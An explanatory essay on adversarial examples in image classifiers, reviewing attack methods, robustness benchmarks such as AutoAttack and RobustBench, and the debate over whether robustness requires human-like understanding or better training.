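# Can image classifiers be made robust to adversarial examples without human-like understanding?

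## Adversarial examples and how robustness is measured

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "truck" or "frog". For more than a decade the best classifiers have been neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic governed by millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure runs through many labelled pictures and adjusts the weights until the network labels most of them correctly. The trained networks do very well on ordinary photographs. But researchers have known since 2013 that someone can make a network return a wrong label, often with high confidence, by changing the pixel values so slightly that people looking at the picture do not notice. An input altered on purpose so that a model mislabels it, although its correct label has not changed, is called an adversarial example.

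Some researchers think image classifiers will remain vulnerable to adversarial examples until they understand the objects in an image and what those objects mean. Others think that more data, larger networks and better training may be enough. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of how attackers make adversarial examples and what published robustness figures measure.

### What a classifier computes

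A classifier takes a list of numbers as input. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. Researchers usually divide the raw values by 255, so each number lies between 0 and 1 and the smallest possible change in brightness is 1/255. ImageNet, the other standard collection, holds larger photographs in a thousand classes. Early work also used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 grey values each.

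The network computes one score per class from the list x. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label. Training uses a loss L(θ, x, y), where θ stands for the weights and y for the correct label. The loss is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The training procedure calculates which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, then changes the weight slightly in that direction.

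An attacker can run the same calculation on the pixels. For a CIFAR-10 image, the gradient of the loss with respect to the image is a list of 3,072 numbers, each giving the rate at which the loss would change as one pixel value increased. Calculating this gradient takes about as much computation as one training step.

### The discovery

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) held the network's weights fixed and adjusted the image. They took a correctly labelled image, picked a wrong label, and looked for the smallest change that would make the network assign that label while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. Finding the exact minimum is too hard when the classifier is a neural network, so they approximated it with a standard numerical optimiser. This produced a misclassified version of every sample they tried, for every network they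 studied. They showed altered photographs that AlexNet, a well-known ImageNet classifier of the time, labelled "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 such examples was about 0.0065, less than two brightness steps out of 255.

Random noise reduces accuracy far less than adversarial changes do. When Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST digits, the digits became hardly readable, but the classifier still labeled about half of them correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%.

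The other surprise was transfer, meaning that an adversarial example made for one model can also fool another. The team split the MNIST training images into two halves, trained a network on each, and tested each network on the adversarial examples made for the other. At their original size, the examples caused an error rate of only 5.9%, against 2.4% for random noise of about the same strength. Scaled up to a standard deviation of 0.1, they caused an error rate of 43%, against 2.7% for noise. Because the two networks shared no training images, overfitting to particular images cannot be the whole cause.

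### The linear explanation

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples occupy tiny pockets of the space of images, each very improbable but packed as densely as the rational numbers among the reals. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed a simpler explanation that doesn't require such pockets. Even a model that only adds up weighted inputs has adversarial examples if it has enough inputs.

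An attacker who can change each of the n inputs to a linear score, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, by at most ε raises the score most by increasing every input with a positive weight and decreasing every input with a negative one, each by ε. The contributions then all have the same sign, so the score rises by ε·m·n, where m is the average absolute weight. If the signs of the changes are random instead, the contributions mostly cancel, and for weights of equal size the typical shift is only ε·m·√n.

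For a CIFAR-10 image, n is 3,072. Let every weight have size 0.01 and let ε be 8/255, or about 0.031:

- worst direction: 0.031 × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96
- random signs: 0.031 × 0.01 × √3,072 ≈ 0.017

A change in the worst direction shifts the score about 55 times as far as a typical random one, although no pixel value moves any further. If the classifier says "cat" when the score is above zero, and a picture scores 0.5, random noise nearly always leaves the score between roughly 0.45 and 0.55, but an attacker can lower it to −0.46. More inputs widen this gap. With weights of the same size, four times as many pixel values would double the typical random shift and quadruple the worst one.

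Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that their designers keep them close to linear because this makes them easy to train. If so, an attack that treats the network as linear around the given image should work, with the gradient in the place of the weights:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The fast gradient sign method takes a single step, moving every pixel value by exactly ε in whichever direction raises the loss. On MNIST, ε = 0.25 is a large change, but the nearly black-and-white digits remain easy to read. At that setting, a linear softmax classifier had an error rate of 99.9% and a neural network had one of 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On a preprocessed version of CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.1, the error rate was 87.15%.

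The frequent success of such a crude method is decent evidence for the linear account. Goodfellow and colleagues reported more evidence. Training a network on randomly perturbed digits barely helped (the error rate was 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the noise), as one would expect if random directions mostly cancel. When a neural network and a linear classifier both mislabelled the same adversarial example, they agreed on the wrong class 84.6% of the time, which suggests that both had learned similar weights. A radial basis function network, which is far from linear because it gives a confident answer only near stored points, still had an error rate of 55.4%, but it made those errors with an average confidence of 1.2%. They conceded that linearity does not explain every mistake, or even every one that transfers between models.

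They also concluded from the discovery that classifiers with excellent test scores "are not learning the true underlying concepts that determine the correct output label". They compared such a classifier to a Potemkin village, convincing on natural images and exposed as a fake elsewhere. The error rates show that the networks' labels differ from people's on images very close to ordinary photographs, but they don't establish that missing concepts are the reason. The same paper gives some grounds for doubting that explanation. The researchers point out that a network with enough hidden units can represent practically any function, including one that resists these attacks, but that ordinary training doesn't require resistance. The fault might therefore lie in the training objective.

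### Norms, budgets and what the attacker knows

Without some limit on the attacker, the question of robustness is trivial. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, note that anyone who may change each pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. So researchers fix a perturbation budget, the largest change an attacker may make, and measure the change with a norm, a numerical size for the whole list of pixel changes. Two norms dominate:

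- The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The usual budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.
- The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The usual budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5.

The two budgets allow different changes to an image. Shifting all 3,072 values by 8/255 stays within the L-infinity budget, but the change has an L2 norm of about 1.74, far over the L2 budget of 0.5. The L2 budget lets an attacker shift a single value by 0.5, which the L-infinity budget forbids.

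Attacks with such a limit are norm-bounded. An unrestricted attack may change the image in any way that leaves its correct label clear to people, such as by tilting or recolouring it. Norm-bounded attacks are much easier to study because a computer can check a norm more easily than it can check how people would label an image. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, describe robustness to small norm-bounded changes as necessary but not sufficient. A classifier that withstands these changes may still be fooled by others.

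Robustness depends on what the attacker knows as well as on the perturbation budget. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's weights and can compute its gradients. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines a black-box attack as one in which the attacker can only observe the model's outputs. Such an attacker can exploit transfer by training a substitute model, attacking it, and trying the resulting examples on the target. Most robustness figures are for white-box attacks, on the principle that a defence should not depend on secrecy.

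### From one step to many

The fast gradient sign method trusts the gradient at the original image all the way out to the edge of the budget. If the loss curves along the way, one long step can miss the worst point. Projected gradient descent, which Mądry and colleagues made the standard attack, takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

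The attacker starts from a random point within the budget. At each round every pixel value moves by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then pulls the result back inside the budget; for L-infinity this means clipping every value that has strayed more than ε from the original. (The attack climbs the loss, so "descent" is a misnomer unless one thinks of the loss with its sign reversed.)

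The figures for one CIFAR-10 network show how much the extra steps matter. The team had hardened this network by adversarial training, which means training it on images that were attacked anew as it learned. The budget was 8 brightness levels out of 255, and α was 2.

| Attack on the same network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| One step, white-box | 56.1% |
| 7 steps, white-box | 50.0% |
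| 20 steps, white-box | 45.8% |
| 7 steps, transferred from a separately trained hardened copy | 64.2% |
| 7 steps, transferred from an ordinarily trained copy | 86.0% |

The network would seem almost immune from the last row alone. Mądry and colleagues also found successful perturbations that pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, which the purely linear explanation does not allow for.

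To test whether a better attack could push the figure far below 45.8%, the team restarted the procedure from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The searches ended at many different places, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. The team conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do significantly better. This has held up reasonably well for their own network, but plain projected gradient descent gave badly misleading results for many other defences.

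### Why robust accuracy is only an upper estimate

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model labels correctly, which researchers can count exactly. Robust accuracy is the share that the model labels correctly under every change within the budget. Nobody can test every change, and Croce and colleagues note that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so in practice it becomes infeasible as networks grow. Researchers instead attack each image and report the share still labelled correctly under the strongest attack tried. A successful attack proves that an image is vulnerable, but a failed one may only mean that the attack was weak, so the true robust accuracy is equal to or lower than the published figure. Certification methods give a lower bound by proving that no attack can succeed on certain images, but this bound is often far too low.

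Attacks can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. If a network gives the correct class a probability extremely close to 1, the gradient of the usual loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attacker has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the class scores by a large constant is enough to cause this without changing the predicted labels. Hiding the gradient, in this way or another, is called gradient masking, and many defences have done it. Wiyatno and colleagues recount that attackers defeated defensive distillation, once the leading defence, within a year, and defeated a batch of defences accepted at a major conference in 2018 shortly after the acceptance decisions.

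Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built a standard test against this problem, AutoAttack, which runs four attacks and counts the classifier as failing on an image if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that choose their own step size, one using the ordinary loss and the other a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the classifier's scores. The third searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes without using gradients, so masking the gradient does not stop it. The variety matters, since one CIFAR-10 defence kept 89.48% accuracy against the gradient descent attack with the ordinary loss but 0.00% against the one with the other loss.

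Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one, and in 13 cases the drop exceeded ten percentage points. Robust accuracy for the hardened network of Mądry and colleagues fell only three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%.

The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack, at the budgets given above. Its maintainers exclude models that have zero gradients, make random choices, or run an optimisation loop while classifying, since these features tend to obstruct attacks without making a model much more robust. AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. It cut one defence's reported robust accuracy from 52.4% to 18.5%, but Croce and colleagues noticed that Square Attack had worked better on this defence than the gradient attacks, a warning sign of masking. They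 restarted Square Attack 30 times, which reduced accuracy to 7.4%. This was a simple adaptive attack, meaning one designed for the particular defence being tested. RobustBench lists the results of adaptive attacks when they lower accuracy further than the standard attacks do.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the robust models on the leaderboard with the best ordinary classifiers. On CIFAR-10, the best ordinary clean accuracy is 99.50%. After years of work aimed at this test, the most robust model listed has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%, so it still misclassifies about a quarter of the test images when changes of up to 8 brightness steps in 255 are allowed. The average robust accuracy across all 98 listed models is 53.44%.

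## The two positions, stated premise by premise

Leaderboard figures alone can't settle whether classifiers need to work at a higher semantic level, treating an image as objects, parts, relations and meanings instead of pixel patterns. We first have to define "fix" and "semantic", which people on both sides have used in several ways.

### Three meanings of "fixed"

Let f(x) be the label that a classifier gives to an image x, and let h(x) be the label that people agree on after a good look. Someone who says that adversarial examples are fixed could mean any of three things:

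- Robustness within a budget: for a test image x with the correct label y, f(x′) = y for every x′ within distance ε of x.
- Robustness to unrestricted attacks: f(x′) = y for every x′ that an attacker can make from x while people still see a y in it.
- Full agreement with people: f(x) = h(x) for every image on which people agree, including images that never began as photographs.

RobustBench estimates how many test images meet the budget condition, but that condition excludes many changes that wouldn't stop a person from recognising the object. The attack in *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (2018) changes an image's colours but keeps its shapes, because people rely heavily on shape to recognise objects. Turning a pure red pixel pure green moves two of its three colour values across the whole range, about 32 times the usual budget of 8/255, yet people can still see that a red truck painted green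 is a truck. The attacked classifier labelled only 5.7% of the recoloured images correctly.

Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, argues that the perturbation budget has made the research problem somewhat contrived and has steered researchers towards networks that aren't expressive enough. He prefers to look for architectures that can handle visible perturbations, rotation, blur, shadow and partly hidden objects all at once. Whether the budget is too narrow depends partly on what one wants robustness for. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) distinguishes the scientific goal of building a machine that reasons as people do, which calls for robustness to every semantically meaningful change, from the practical goal of building a classifier for a car or clinic that does not fail on slightly altered inputs. It adds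 that the two goals can conflict and that the practical one needs its own theory.

Taken literally, robustness to unrestricted attacks comes close to full agreement with people. As Davis pointed out in *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), an attacker with a large enough budget can turn any image into any other. A classifier that withstands every unrestricted attack would therefore match people on every image in which they clearly see one of the listed classes. In practice, researchers test one family of changes at a time, such as recolouring, so a good result covers only that family.

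Classifiers that are robust within a budget, however, can still disagree a good deal. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, took four ImageNet classifiers adversarially trained with a budget of 4/255 and searched for pictures on which two of them disagreed. They adjusted the inputs of an image generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into a picture, until one classifier favoured "lion", say, and the other "garbage truck". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each of the 1,008 pictures.

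The participants mostly agreed with one another. The majority choice of the others predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, but the four classifiers predicted it only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on pictures designed to make them disagree with another model. Since the two classifiers always disagree on such a picture, exactly one of them matches any given answer, and the scores have to average about 50%. The result therefore shows only that people did not consistently side with any of the four. A better comparison comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They matched people's answers 67.3% of the time on average, while people matched one another 81.3% of the time.

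### Four meanings of "semantic"

"A higher semantic level" is just as loose a phrase. It could require a classifier to do any of the following:

- use the cues that people use, such as the outline of a bird, and ignore faint patterns that people can't see;
- represent parts and concepts explicitly, so that the label "bird" depends on separate findings of a beak, wings and feathers;
- model how images are produced, and look for the object, pose and lighting most likely to have given rise to the picture;
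- reason in language, by describing the picture in words and checking whether the description makes sense.

A classifier could do one of these things without the others. A network might classify entirely by shape and use no language beyond its class labels. A system that reasons fluently about a picture may get its description from a vision network that a small perturbation can fool, in which case it reasons from a false description. Representing objects by their parts also gives little protection if an attacker can make the beak detector respond to a truck.

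Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, describes an experiment in which Zhou and Firestone showed people nonsense images that networks label with confidence, and asked them to guess the network's label. People guessed well above chance for most of the images. Zhou and Firestone suggested that networks judge resemblance much as people do, but cannot tell what something looks like from what it is. If they are right, networks already use some of the same cues as people, but lack something closer to a concept of the object.

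### The argument for necessity

The case for thinking that robustness requires understanding has four premises:

1. Classifiers base their labels partly on cues that mean nothing to people.
2. An attacker can change these cues while people go on seeing the same object.
3. Training on labels and on perturbed images cannot remove all of these cues.
4. Only human-like understanding can.

If all four hold, adversarial examples will persist until classifiers have human-like understanding.

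The premise about meaningless cues is widespread. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) repeats it cautiously, suggesting that networks might rely on "superficial statistical correlations". This could happen because a faint texture that goes with birds lowers the training loss just as a wing does. Researchers call such a pattern a non-robust feature when a small perturbation can reverse it.

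But a cue can be meaningless to people and still be hard to attack. For example, a toy classifier could separate birds from trucks by the average blueness along the top edge of the picture, since birds often appear against the sky. It labels a picture "bird" when the average is above 0.55. An attacker who can change each pixel value by at most 8/255 can shift the average by at most 0.031, so a bird picture with a blueness of 0.70 keeps its label. The classifier is robust to this attacker on this picture, although it uses no information about the bird. An attacker without that limit could change the label by putting the bird in front of a hedge.

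The same example shows what is right about the premise that training leaves some cues in place. Adversarial training looks for weights θ that make the following quantity small, on average over the training images:

max L(θ, x + δ, y), over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here δ is the attacker's change to the image. This objective doesn't penalize a cue that survives every permitted δ, such as the blue sky. Such a cue may remain after training, so the premise looks strong if "fixed" means robust to unrestricted attacks. But relying on the sky does no harm to robustness within a budget. That depends only on whether training can remove the cues that a small change can reverse, which has to be tested by experiment.

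"Only" is the hardest word in the argument to defend. Even if adversarial training fails, defending the word requires ruling out every other approach, such as a different architecture that happens to ignore faint patterns. It also requires showing that understanding can't come out of training itself. If a large enough network learned the cues people use because only those survived the attacks, both camps would be partly right, since robustness would require understanding and better training would supply it.

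The strength of the conclusion depends on what "fixed" means. If it means full agreement with people, the classifier must change its label whenever people would change theirs, and only then. Such a classifier is semantic almost by definition, if "semantic" means using the cues that people use. An exception is a giant table listing every possible image with its human label, which would agree with people everywhere without using those cues.

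The table could not exist in practice, since there are about 10^7398 possible CIFAR-10 images, but it shows that matching labels is different from understanding. Full agreement on labels also doesn't imply that the classifier represents parts, models how images arise or reasons in words. If robustness is only required within a budget, it is an empirical question whether an accurate classifier can ignore all changes of up to 8/255 without using the cues people use.

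### The argument for better training

The opposing case also has premises that can fail separately:

1. Ordinary training rewards correct labels on ordinary images only, and this is why nearby altered images go wrong.
2. Some network, perhaps a much larger one, labels the altered images correctly too.
3. With enough capacity and data, adversarial training finds such a network.

If these hold, more capacity, data and training will remove adversarial examples, whether or not the resulting classifier understands anything.

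The first two premises draw on Goodfellow and colleagues' points about what a large enough network can represent and what ordinary training leaves out. The third premise is much less secure. Training may never find a suitable network even if one exists, or there may be too few training images to determine how the network should behave around new ones. Even if the argument succeeds, it covers only the kinds of change included in training, so it gives no reason to expect the network to agree with people about the pictures that Reznik and colleagues generated.

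### What would count as evidence

The necessity claim says that every robust classifier has human-like understanding. It does not say that every classifier with understanding is robust. The four possible findings therefore have different weight:

| | Robust classifier | Fragile classifier |
|---|---|---|
| With human-like understanding | Compatible with necessity | Refutes only the claim that understanding is sufficient |
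| Without human-like understanding | Refutes necessity | Compatible with necessity |

If a model that describes pictures fluently gives a wrong answer after a small perturbation, that is evidence against the view that language is enough for robustness. Robustness might still require language along with something else. A single robust classifier without semantics would be much stronger evidence against the necessity claim.

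Such a classifier would be difficult to identify. Published robust accuracy is an upper estimate, so a better attack may later show that the classifier was fragile. Researchers would also need a test for understanding that doesn't depend on robustness. Otherwise, someone who thinks understanding is necessary could treat robustness itself as proof of understanding, and no result could count against the claim. Supporters of better training can similarly explain any failure by saying that the network was still too small. Their claim would be easier to test if they forecast how much capacity and data would be enough.

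### The exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who both work on AI safety, disagreed in 2018 about what training can achieve. Adversarial examples came up as a test case while they were discussing Christiano's plan for training trustworthy AI. Davis quotes the central passages.

Yudkowsky expected gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights, to produce "weird squiggles" in whatever the network learned. These are irregularities that don't show on typical inputs but cause the network to mislabel special inputs that look typical by the standard of the training data. He did not deny that gradient descent could in principle produce human-level thinking, since natural selection had done so. But he claimed that nobody could remove the squiggles just by adding computing power, even as much as the universe could supply. He predicted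 that by the time anyone was trying to build human-level AI with machine learning, Goodfellow would not have found a competitive training method free of squiggles that a powerful intelligence could find. He would still happily see Goodfellow get a billion dollars to try.

Christiano replied that he didn't really know what "squiggles" meant. He argued that if a model does badly on unfamiliar data, one can retrain it on that data and repeat. He guessed that labeling all perturbations of natural images correctly requires a bigger network than labeling most of them correctly, but that adversarial training would probably work with enough capacity and data. He asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

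They also disagreed about how much trouble to expect. Yudkowsky said that if Christiano were right, generative adversarial networks (pairs of networks in which one generates images and the other learns to distinguish them from real ones) would have worked more or less at the first attempt. Christiano replied that, by Goodfellow's account, they had worked on the night Goodfellow thought of them. Christiano was comfortable with a lot of tinkering, as long as the work didn't grow in proportion to the size of the AI project.

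The two forecasts could both be right because they cover different conditions. Christiano's was about perturbations of natural images, with no limit on capacity or data. Yudkowsky's covered any input that a powerful search could find, which is closer to unrestricted attacks, and assumed amounts of computing power that could exist. The leaderboard figures favour Yudkowsky so far, since even the most robust models fail on many images when perturbations are small. But he did not argue that classifiers need human-like understanding. He was pessimistic about gradient descent and similar methods, which supports the premise that training leaves bad cues behind but gives little evidence about what would remove them.

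### Whether adversarial training treats the cause

Looking back in 2024, Davis leaned towards Christiano, though he said that he was not an expert and that it might be too early to tell. He had two reasons. First, Mądry and colleagues had hardened a digit classifier by adversarial training, and an attacker could fool it only by making changes that people could recognise, such as deleting part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7 or a 4. Second, Gaziv and colleagues found that images made to fool adversarially trained networks also changed people's answers. Davis concluded that better methods, perhaps with more computing power, might remove the squiggles.

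This evidence counts against a strong version of the premise that training can't instil people's cues. It doesn't refute the claim that robustness requires human-like understanding, because the networks became more robust and more human-like together. Reznik and colleagues also caution that images can transfer from networks to people when the two share only some of their cues, so successful transfer does not show that they draw the boundaries between classes in the same places.

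In a reply to Davis, Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, suggested that adversarial training only patches symptoms. He wrote that classifiers give too much weight to fine pixel detail and answer confidently even when that detail and the overall shape point to different classes, where a sensible observer would hesitate. Adversarial training may teach a network to discount certain details without teaching it to handle conflicting evidence. Dai presented this as an impression from a video on the subject, so it is more a hypothesis than a finding. One can test it by checking whether the robustness carries over when the attacker switches to a kind of change that the training left out. Much of it should carry over if training repairs the cause, but little should if training only patches symptoms.

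Dai's other objection is that correct labels are hard to get for images that have been changed a lot. Adversarial training needs a list of permitted attacks and a correct label for every attacked image. Researchers avoid labelling each one by hand by assuming that every image within a small distance of a labelled photograph has the same label. This assumption fails for large changes, and asking people to label arbitrary images instead is slow and expensive. People might also mislabel images designed to mislead them.

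Stanislav Fort, a researcher who has built robust classifiers without adversarial training, made a related argument in 2024. He described adversarial training as enumeration, in which the developer finds attacked images and adds them to the training set with the right labels, removing mistakes one at a time. He argued that the space of images is too rich for this to keep up as images get larger and classes more numerous. He thinks human vision works fundamentally differently, and that no small change to a picture of a cat would make a person see a rocket.

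Taken literally, the enumeration argument would rule out robustness that models already have. With a budget of 8 brightness steps up or down, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 settings, which gives roughly 10^3780 permitted versions of a single picture. Training can cover only a tiny fraction of them. Yet the best model on the leaderboard correctly classifies about three quarters of unseen test images under attacks designed to find its weak points, so it must have learned something general about small changes. Fort grants that vision models have gained some robustness even against adaptive white-box attacks. His argument is more convincing as the claim that what a network learns from one kind of attack may not extend to other kinds. In that form, it leads to the same prediction as Dai's.

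### Whether people's cues are the right standard

In the argument for necessity, cues that mean nothing to people count as defects. Buckner doubts that this is always fair. Researchers at first took these cues for noise, meaning accidental quirks of the training images, but experiments showed that many of them help predict the labels of new images. Such cues may be signal, meaning real properties of the objects, but Buckner points to a third possibility, the artifact, which is a by-product of processing that is useful for prediction. A lens flare in a photograph, for example, indicates where the light source is, but there is no flare in the scene. Buckner also describes cycling through a German forest where flickering sunlight gave him a visual migraine. For a time he had these migraines nowhere else, so the shimmering pattern he saw was a perfect predictor of the forest, even though it was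 not a feature of the forest.

But some cues that people can't see are real. Many animals have an extra type of colour receptor, and a bird with one may see a striking display in plumage that looks plain and dark to people. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that people notice certain properties because tracking them helped their ancestors survive. Buckner accepts this as a practical reason to trust familiar cues, but it doesn't show that unfamiliar ones are unreliable. He suggests intervention as one way to tell real cues from artifacts. Medicine that stops the migraine removes the shimmering pattern but doesn't change the forest, which is good evidence that the pattern was an artifact.

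Buckner also says there is usually no fact about what an adversarial example "really" depicts, because it was created artificially to make people and networks respond differently. This seems too strong for norm-bounded attacks on photographs. If the photograph was of a truck, changing the pixel values by a few brightness steps doesn't alter that, and a classifier that answers "frog" is wrong about the truck as well as disagreeing with people. His doubt is more convincing for the pictures that Reznik and colleagues generated. Those aren't photographs of real objects, so the participants' majority choice is the only standard available, and a classifier that departs from it disagrees with people but gets no fact about the world wrong.

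## Whether classifiers rely on cues that mean nothing to people

The argument that robustness requires human-like understanding starts from the premise that classifiers label images partly by cues that mean nothing to people. The best-known evidence for this premise comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They trained a network on pictures whose labels all look wrong to a person, and the network still learned to label a good share of ordinary photographs correctly. It must have learned from something in those pictures that people don't notice.

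### Useful cues that break easily

Ilyas and colleagues call any function f that turns an image x into a number a feature. With two classes, written y = +1 and y = −1, they sort features by two averages over the data:

- f is useful if y·f(x) is above zero on average, so that the feature tends to have the same sign as the label.
- f is robustly useful if y·f(x + δ) is still above zero on average when an attacker picks the worst permitted change δ for each image.

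A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

For example, let positive values of a feature indicate a bird and negative values a truck. The toy classifier's blue-sky cue, measured from its threshold of 0.55, might average +0.20 for birds and −0.20 for trucks. A second feature, the strength of a faint checkerboard pattern in the pixels, averages only +0.01 and −0.01. The attacker can again push either feature 0.031 in the wrong direction. For birds, the sky average falls from 0.20 to 0.169, which still indicates a bird, but the checkerboard average falls from 0.01 to −0.021, which indicates a truck. If the checkerboard hardly varies from one bird picture to the next, it predicts the labels of unaltered pictures as well as the sky does. Ordinary training rewards only correct prediction, so it does not favour the sky over the checkerboard.

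### Learning from labels that look wrong

To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a new training set:

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image they chose a target class and ran 100 steps of projected gradient descent, with an L2 budget of 0.5, to make the network assign that class.
3. They saved the altered image with the target class as its label.
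4. They trained a new network from scratch on the saved images, and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

In one version they chose the target class at random, so what a person sees in the picture is almost unrelated to the label. In the other they always used the next class in the list, so they labeled every dog "frog". The second version is the harsher test because a network that relies on what dogs look like will learn to call them frogs, and so will misclassify real dogs. The team also ran both versions on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones such as "dog" and "bird".

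| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, random targets as labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, next class as label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The CIFAR-10 network trained on next-class labels gave the shifted label to only 16.2% of the test photographs, compared with about 10% or 11% for guessing, so it had followed the added patterns more than the visible objects. As a control, the team made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network instead. Perturbations of the allowed size rarely change such a network's label, so the attack should add few useful patterns. The result reversed, with the new network giving the shifted label to 65.5% of the photographs and the true label to 5.8%.

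### Taking the fragile cues out

If non-robust features cause the vulnerability, a training set without them should produce a more robust network even under ordinary training. Nobody can delete such features from a photograph directly, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to filter them out. For each training image x, they picked another training image at random and altered it over 1,000 steps, until the robust network's last internal layer produced nearly the same response to it as to x. They then gave the altered image x's label. The altered image contains the features of x that the robust network uses, and anything left from the starting image is unrelated to the label.

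They then trained a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way, and repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the filter for comparison. The last two columns give accuracy on CIFAR-10 under L2 attacks.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, images filtered by an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
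| Ordinary, images filtered by a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

The third row is evidence against the idea that ordinary training yields a fragile network whatever the data. But the effect is partial, since adversarial training on the original images gave more than three times the robust accuracy at the larger budget. The figures also predate AutoAttack, though the team tried attacks of up to 2,500 steps and a different loss, which never lowered accuracy by more than two points. And the method still requires adversarial training to produce the robust filter.

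### Leaks, mixtures and plain bugs

The online journal Distill invited other researchers to test these claims. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that two of those researchers, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first but reproduced the experiment with wrong-looking labels. Researchers disagreed about what the result means.

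One worry is that the attack adds a little of the target's visible appearance. A perturbation aimed at "cat" might add a trace of cat ears, too faint to notice in any one picture but consistent enough across thousands for a network to learn from. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that such robust cues could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy when the targets were random. He found no sign of this in the next-class version, where the faint trace would have to outweigh the picture's visible content, which points to the wrong answer.

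Goh raised a subtler problem in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019). A feature can count as non-robust because it combines a robust, useful cue with a fragile, useless one. For example, a feature might be the sum of "has pointed ears" and a meaningless pixel pattern. An attacker can reverse the sum by changing only the pattern, although only the ears help predict the label. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition allows this but argue that their experiment rules it out. If the attack had changed only useless patterns, the next-class network would have learned to connect real ears with the wrong label and would have failed on ordinary photographs.

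The most important reply is Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He suspected that projected gradient descent finds useful features because of the way it searches. The direction that makes a network see a plane in a picture of a dog probably makes the picture bluer, since planes usually appear against the sky. So he designed an attack to avoid such features. He trained ten extra networks on the same task and searched for a change that makes the target network f answer with the wrong class t while the ten others still give the correct class y:

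minimise L(f, x′, t) + the average of L(fᵢ, x′, y) over the ten other networks

A pattern that really does indicate planes should influence all eleven networks, so this search rejects it. Nakkiran then repeated the next-class experiment with both kinds of attack. These are his CIFAR-10 figures for an L-infinity budget of 8/255:

| | Ordinary attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gets the target class from the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
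| Gets the target class from a freshly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Network trained on the examples: gives true label | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Network trained on the examples: gives shifted label | 40.4% | 75.9% |

His examples fool one network almost every time, but they rarely transfer to other networks, and a new network trained on them learns nothing useful about real photographs. They exploit quirks of that first network's weights. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples adversarial bugs, to distinguish them from attacks that use non-robust features.

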